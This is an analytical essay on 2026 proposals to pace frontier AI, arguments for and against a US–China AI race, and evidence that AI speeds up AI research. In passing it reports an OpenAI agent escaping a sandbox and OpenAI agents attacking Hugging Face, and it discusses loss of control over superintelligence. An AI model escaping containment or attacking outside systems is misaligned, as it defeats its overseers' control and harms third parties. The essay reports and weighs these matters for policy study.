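Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says which abilities China would need to lead in, by how much or for how long, to dominate anyone. This is a fair criticism of a short passage on which much of the argument depends.

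He is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China could use it as an obedient weapon. Amodei's argument allows for both possibilities. If Chinese developers lost control of their AI, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, their government could "militarily dominate democracies".

### The appeals of 30 November

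Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no legislation in response. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of three AI labs again made the case for slowing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave an "early outline" of a federal law based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail. Lifland is a co-author of *AI 2027* and wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The principles are:

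1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After developing a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.
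5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies do not train or deploy models past certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The government could also block a release, a training run or a model's internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Commerce Department had published no standard before it restricted two of his company's models in June. Lifland also supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of assessing AI risk is so undeveloped.

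The speed limit is the most original of the five principles. Amodei does not object to companies using AI for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. A law that separates the two is hard to write because many kinds of work lie between them. Its waiting period avoids this problem by controlling when a company may use a new model for any research. Unlike a review before public release, it also affects models that companies keep to themselves.

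In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. The delay is longer than 60 days because a developer has to wait after each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Using his group's modelling, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

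These estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording would apply it only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Even with the generous assumption, the wait would gain months, less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for. The agency's power to extend the wait could therefore matter more than the initial 60 or 90 days.

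Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI surpasses people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to set such limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

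They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Before each word of a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually appear had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". Calculating it takes little computing power, and laboratories could compare their models if they all used the same text. But later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss some of the abilities that worry people most.

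The memo leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Altman and Brockman say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Amodei writes as if good alignment and security would make the risks very small, but Altman and Brockman warn that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

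Hassabis asked for the least, endorsing a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Most governments could sign such a pact without changing what any company does next year, so its importance would depend on the rules that followed.

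### What the companies have done themselves

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

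Anthropic will also try out the waiting period, but for 14 days, well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone.

OpenAI says that in September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the company's computer systems. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong.

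The longest delay may have the smallest effect on progress. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining sets back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, he expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a good way to judge how much the delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but how much safer it makes anyone depends on what the security and alignment staff achieve in the meantime.

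In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Part of the explanation is competition. All the laboratories might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, which is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Amodei concluded in November that only a law could make every company comply.

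### Sacks's replies

Sacks answered within a day of the September essay. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI did not want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to, since they were the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what the companies wanted in return. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

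He is right that a company can slow down by itself without anyone's permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI have shown. An agreement among competitors is legally harder, because American antitrust law forbids rivals to restrict output together, and agreeing to delay new models looks much like such a restriction. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that the ban protected public safety. Leicht notes that the President might be able to use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Even if the government promised not to sue, customers and smaller rivals could.

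A law imposing the same limits on every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making an agreement among themselves. By turning to legislation in November, Amodei therefore answered Sacks on antitrust, but such a law would require the government to do exactly what Sacks opposes.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes a company pay when its product harms someone. This gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to judge a model before its release. But courts act after the harm is done, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. Because a developer can lose no more than everything it owns, it has too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

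Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that regulation should come "in addition to" liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But Amodei would hold companies liable only when they failed to take reasonable care. The European Union will be stricter from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

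By November Sacks's answer was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb, and that the approach could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. But Amodei's principles are for frontier models, so they would not cover a bank that adapts a small model to read loan applications. A start-up that wants to compete at the frontier already has to spend enormous sums on chips, and a few evaluators would add little to that. The waiting period might even help such a start-up, because it delays whichever company has the best new model.

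Sacks's objection would be stronger if Congress extended the rules to small models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Bessent made a different complaint in October, when he told the laboratories to take responsibility for their risks, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei at least tries to offer solutions.

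### The dissenters and the leaked bill

The industry is divided. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported Amodei in September, but that Huang dissented. Parekh sides with Huang. Zuckerberg has not joined the call either, and his position may matter more to a voluntary agreement because Meta trains its own large models, while Nvidia mainly sells the chips. Leicht warns that if even one major developer stays out, the risk remains almost as great.

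Other critics would like tougher rules but do not want Amodei to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition can make the dangers of AI worse. But Anthropic was then winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observes that the worries behind Amodei's essay were not enough to make him delay the sale. Anthropic went public in November, so it now also has shareholders who expect it to grow. Karpf concludes that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are.

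A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress gave these critics some evidence. Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a demanding test, because clear evidence may come too late to prevent the harm. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

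Amodei's November principles are stronger on all three points. Agencies would license any outside organisation that tests models, the government could block a model for "unacceptable" risk through an administrative process, and states could go further than the federal law in most areas. Either the criticism changed his position or he had always wanted more than his company's draft contained. But the principles are still only an outline, and companies usually lobby most effectively over the wording of a bill.

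## The case for ending the race

Amodei wants to slow the race but keep America in front, while other critics want to end it. Some are researchers who accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain decisive power, and conclude that nobody should try to be first. Others are politicians on the left and the right, who mostly distrust the AI companies.

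### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded to people who wanted America to build superintelligence through something like the Manhattan Project. They oppose trying to reach superintelligence before China does, but don't object to America staying ahead in technology generally.

The argument for ending the race starts from two premises borrowed from its opponents, which it does not defend. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Its abilities would have to advance too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to overcome their nuclear weapons. The second premise is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to survive. A government that did not understand it would have no reason to race.

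If both premises are true, the race could cause a war before anyone finished it. China would expect an American project to make its nuclear weapons useless, so it would have a reason to stop the project while it still could. It might hack the data centres or launch a limited attack on them, betting that America would not start a nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to escape this danger:

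- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and America has no need to.
- America hides the project. This is unlikely to work, given the size of the data centres and the skill of Chinese spies.
- China thinks it can still win. But then the race is very close, and America has no months to spare for safety.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants America to have a two-year lead so that it can spend some of that time on safety, because a longer lead gives China more reason to attack.

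A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but they argue that their opponents' premise, that leading in AI gives decisive power, makes it both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that made it. And if its abilities grew suddenly, its developers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale.

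Even an obedient superintelligence might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. If it could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also use it to overpower everyone else at home, making a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the government would have to work fast and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to object.

The argument about war is the easiest to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose racing, but point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, and note that the United States risked nuclear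 war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

The argument about power at home does not depend on how foreign governments behave, so it is harder to rebut. Anyone who trusts American courts and elections to restrain a president with a superintelligence has to explain how those institutions would do so.

### A question of trust

People who favour racing often describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one among the AI companies. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

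They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. The country should hold back if

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

With these payoffs, it needs to be only about 11 percent confident in its rival, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

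The result depends heavily on the low payoff assigned to racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would not race. If it were more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks America could win the race safely would choose a number above 10. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous winning would be, which game theory cannot settle.

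Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race even if it took the danger seriously. In their example, America thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it races. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the choice.

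### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals would not wait for an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predicted that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

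The sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on the rival project, and might then secretly tamper with it, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling systems or power stations that data centres depend on, and after that bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. To keep the threat credible but limited, they want governments to prepare their cyberweapons in advance, agree on which AI projects are threatening and which are acceptable, and build data centres far from cities.

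They also reject a voluntary moratorium. Their scheme relies on fear of sabotage to restrain states, so the states don't need to trust one another.

Detection is a serious weakness of the scheme. Its key assumption, according to *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier development, is that there is some level of AI progress that a rival could notice and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether the AI inside has begun to do most of the research. A government could attack too early and start a conflict over an ordinary business, or attack so late that the AI might be able to defend itself.

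Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, because a government retaliates after a launch, which it can detect within minutes. Sabotage has to come before the harm, when the evidence is still uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also questions whether one state could get decisively ahead, since America and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most plausible route to dominance is fully autonomous AI research, which could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. If so, governments would have even less time to notice the growing lead.

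Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn of escalation and think deterrence would slow AI development without stopping it. They add that deterrence becomes unstable if a country protects its project well enough to survive an attack.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the American government, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to make America's AI industry so resilient that attacking it would achieve little. Their model is the Cold War, which became more stable once each side's weapons could survive a first strike. The comparison works only if being second in the AI race is tolerable. A Soviet leader could accept that American missiles would survive an attack because his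 own would too. But a Chinese leader who expected superintelligence to cancel out China's missiles would find a well-protected American project more frightening than a vulnerable one.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for another RAND project, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, and dropping the threat of preventive war. That addresses the Chinese leader's fear, but it again requires trust.

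### How talk of a race can create one

All these schemes assume that two countries want to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these people believe the story and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees regulating them as helping China.

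Talk of an AI race risks creating one. Chinese leaders who hear Trump say that whoever wins AI wins may decide to compete, and Americans would then cite the Chinese response as proof that they had been right. Katzke and Futerman cite an example from before Trump's return, an October 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", meaning that the West would permanently hold the position it had at the end of the Cold War. That phrase would probably worry China's government, which watched the Soviet Union collapse in 1991.

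Some evidence counts against a simple version of this argument. American policy has not matched the rhetoric, since a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. American worries also have some basis. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government wants, which is harder to determine. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's point still matters if the Chinese government is undecided, because American officials could then influence its decision.

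### The politicians

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the broadest public appeal against superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who invented modern AI methods, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts a populist talk show.

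The statement calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it, which in practice is a moratorium with no end date. The ban would not cover today's models. The statement leaves open who would decide whether the conditions had been met, and how a regulator would recognise superintelligence before a company had built it.

Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke at the same event in Washington on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first pacing essay. Both said that AI could be catastrophic and that its billionaire owners had too much power. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted legislation. Bannon thought a law would take too long and preferred that Trump use his executive powers, although Trump had called the fears a hoax the day before. Javaid and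 Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, describe the two men's policy proposals as far apart.

Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can see a building site. But it would slow the use of ordinary AI in hospitals and offices as well as the training of more powerful models, and companies could build abroad instead.

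Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and another populist, prefers licensing and testing. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Two years later they introduced a bill requiring government testing of such models before release. Both plans would let the race continue under supervision, though a strict enough regulator could stop it by refusing licences.

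Democrats also disagree. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, a senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Washington event. The party's leaders have usually asked for public oversight rather than a pause. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI regulation in 2023. The plan that followed in 2024, which he wrote with another Democrat and two Republicans, would have continued the race under supervision, with at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development.

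The alliance against the race is broad, but its members agree on little beyond the view that someone should restrain the companies. That is enough to block a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. To write a new law, however, the members would have to agree on what it should contain.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that is a much weaker opinion than wanting to end the race. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Among Republicans, 54 percent said it was too fast, compared with 76 percent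 of Democrats.

In the same poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

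These answers do not show how people would choose between the two priorities, because respondents could call both important. The survey also had no question about whether they would accept a slowdown that let China catch up. People might well answer differently if a question mentioned China.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They are stricter about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that policy, which is a reason to treat the result with caution, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. The wording of the question also encourages agreement a little, because few people will say they want a technology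 before it is safe.

Taken together, the polls show more support for Amodei's position than for Sanders's data centre moratorium, and at least as much for a conditional ban on superintelligence as for either.

### If only one side stops

The usual objection is that China would not stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned in response to the October 2025 statement that a moratorium by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Vance shares this worry.

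The objection is strong against proposals that would bind only the United States, such as a halt to American data centres or an order from Trump to American companies. The danger of losing control would also remain, since a Chinese superintelligence that escaped would threaten Americans as much as anyone. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country should not hold back if it expects its rival to race. They want an agreement that binds both countries and lets each check on the other. A worldwide ban of the kind the October statement implies would also bind both countries.

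Roussel and colleagues tried to work out when such an agreement would suit both countries' interests. Their model has a leader and a follower, each of which can pause or race, and it assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They found four possible situations:

- If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
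- If the leader is afraid but the follower is not, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- If neither is very afraid, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.

The American Enterprise Institute in effect describes the third situation, and Katzke and Futerman the second. Which one the world is in depends partly on how much a winner would gain, and a smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. It also depends on what the leaders believe, rightly or wrongly. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues saw only limited room for a moratorium, though they thought it was growing as more people came to fear losing control of AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, but Trump did not. In this model, a president who thinks the danger is a hoax will race even if China offers to stop.

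A ban might also become harder to maintain. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which a treaty based on counting large data centres would miss. They therefore put more weight on joint research into AI safety. This could help even without a ban, because whichever country deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. Joint research would require much less of the two governments than a moratorium, but in October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

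## Would an AI lead give decisive power over a rival?

How much is worth risking to win or stop an AI race depends on what the winner would gain. For an AI lead to become decisive power, AI would first have to speed up research so much that the leading country pulled away. The leader would then have to turn better models into weapons or wealth that a nuclear-armed rival could not withstand, and use them before the rival caught up. In 2026 researchers found fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

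### Is AI speeding up AI research?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. The test text was code from OpenAI's own software that the company had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

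AI may not have caused the change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce the same sudden improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

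Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) confirms that loss does not depend on that stage. Two broad indexes of ability also show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). So OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but its models' usefulness did not grow seven times as fast.

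Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a skill closer to research itself: choosing good experiments. They wrote eight new AI research problems and gave each model 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip per problem. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent did the programming every time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

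Researchers compared how much chip time a model and an expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

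The newest models reach a good result much sooner, but the models' final scores have improved no faster than before. Relative to the expert's score, and ignoring chip time, they doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that a computer can score quickly, which may make AI look better at research than it is.

Models do worse on tasks where people have to judge the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent for other researchers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*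 (2026).

The companies have also tried to measure their own research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which is fair because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't measure the speed of research, which would increase very little if the AI kept having to wait for the people doing the other three quarters.

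METR's investigators saw Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI had probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

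Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, but it may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much.

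Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI wrote more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Then on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

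The two statements may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, and such help can matter a great deal to a laboratory without changing its overall pace. He may also have been describing newer models, since Google released several after the report. But the report deserves more weight because it includes measurements and he gave none.

AI is probably speeding up research somewhat at some American laboratories, and a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is plausible. None of the evidence yet shows the runaway improvement that Good imagined.

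### Faster research and the gap between countries

These figures all describe individual models or companies. A country's lead grows only if its rival does not get the same speed-up, and rivals often get it later.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and its laboratories double their speed a year before China's do. During that year, American laboratories make progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, while Chinese laboratories make 12 months' worth, so the gap grows from 6 months of progress to 18. Once Chinese laboratories have also doubled their speed, they can cover that distance in nine months. The American lead has therefore grown from six months to nine, which is useful but far from permanent.

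Something like this has already happened between American companies. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's speed-up let it dominate the frontier for a while, but Anthropic then sped up too and overtook it. This suggests that speeding up early doesn't reliably secure a lasting lead.

The gap between countries could develop differently. American companies can buy similar chips and hire one another's staff, while Chinese companies face export controls. If the best research models stay inside American laboratories, Chinese laboratories will have to build their own or do without. If each speed-up helps produce the next, as in the doubling example, the leader may have achieved a second speed-up by the time its rival matches the first.

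Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing power, so a country with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that tenfold advantage if their models are equally good. If the rival's models choose experiments half as well, the advantage is in effect twentyfold. But a rival with fewer chips and better models could make up some of the difference.

Whether a wider lead would give one country power over another depends on what it could do with better models.

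### Cyber operations

A lead in models would probably matter soonest in hacking, which needs no factories. For example, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years when the model found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing.

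The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker, so a government that could secretly forge these signatures might install its own software on a rival's machines.

So AI can now find weaknesses of strategic value that human experts have missed. But this discovery helped defenders. HAWK was not yet in use, Anthropic published the attack, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

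Defenders would gain less if a spy agency found such a flaw and kept it secret. They would be exposed until their own models could find it too and everyone had installed the fix. A browser can update itself within days, but a power station may run the same control software for twenty years and may have to shut down to change it. A leader six months ahead could therefore have much longer than six months to attack some targets, though it would have to get in without revealing the flaw.

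Defenders have some advantages. They can inspect their own source code, test their systems as often as they like and disconnect the most important ones. If American companies fix flaws in open-source software, its Chinese users benefit too. Defenders and attackers are therefore unlikely to gain equally, and which side gains more will vary by system.

A successful cyberattack may still have only a temporary effect. The Stuxnet virus, which America and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. In the first hours of its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's army relied on, but Ukraine kept fighting. These cases may understate what future attacks could do, because the Hugging Face incident suggests that such attacks could involve many more agents acting together. But they show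 that a country can recover if it survives the first few weeks.

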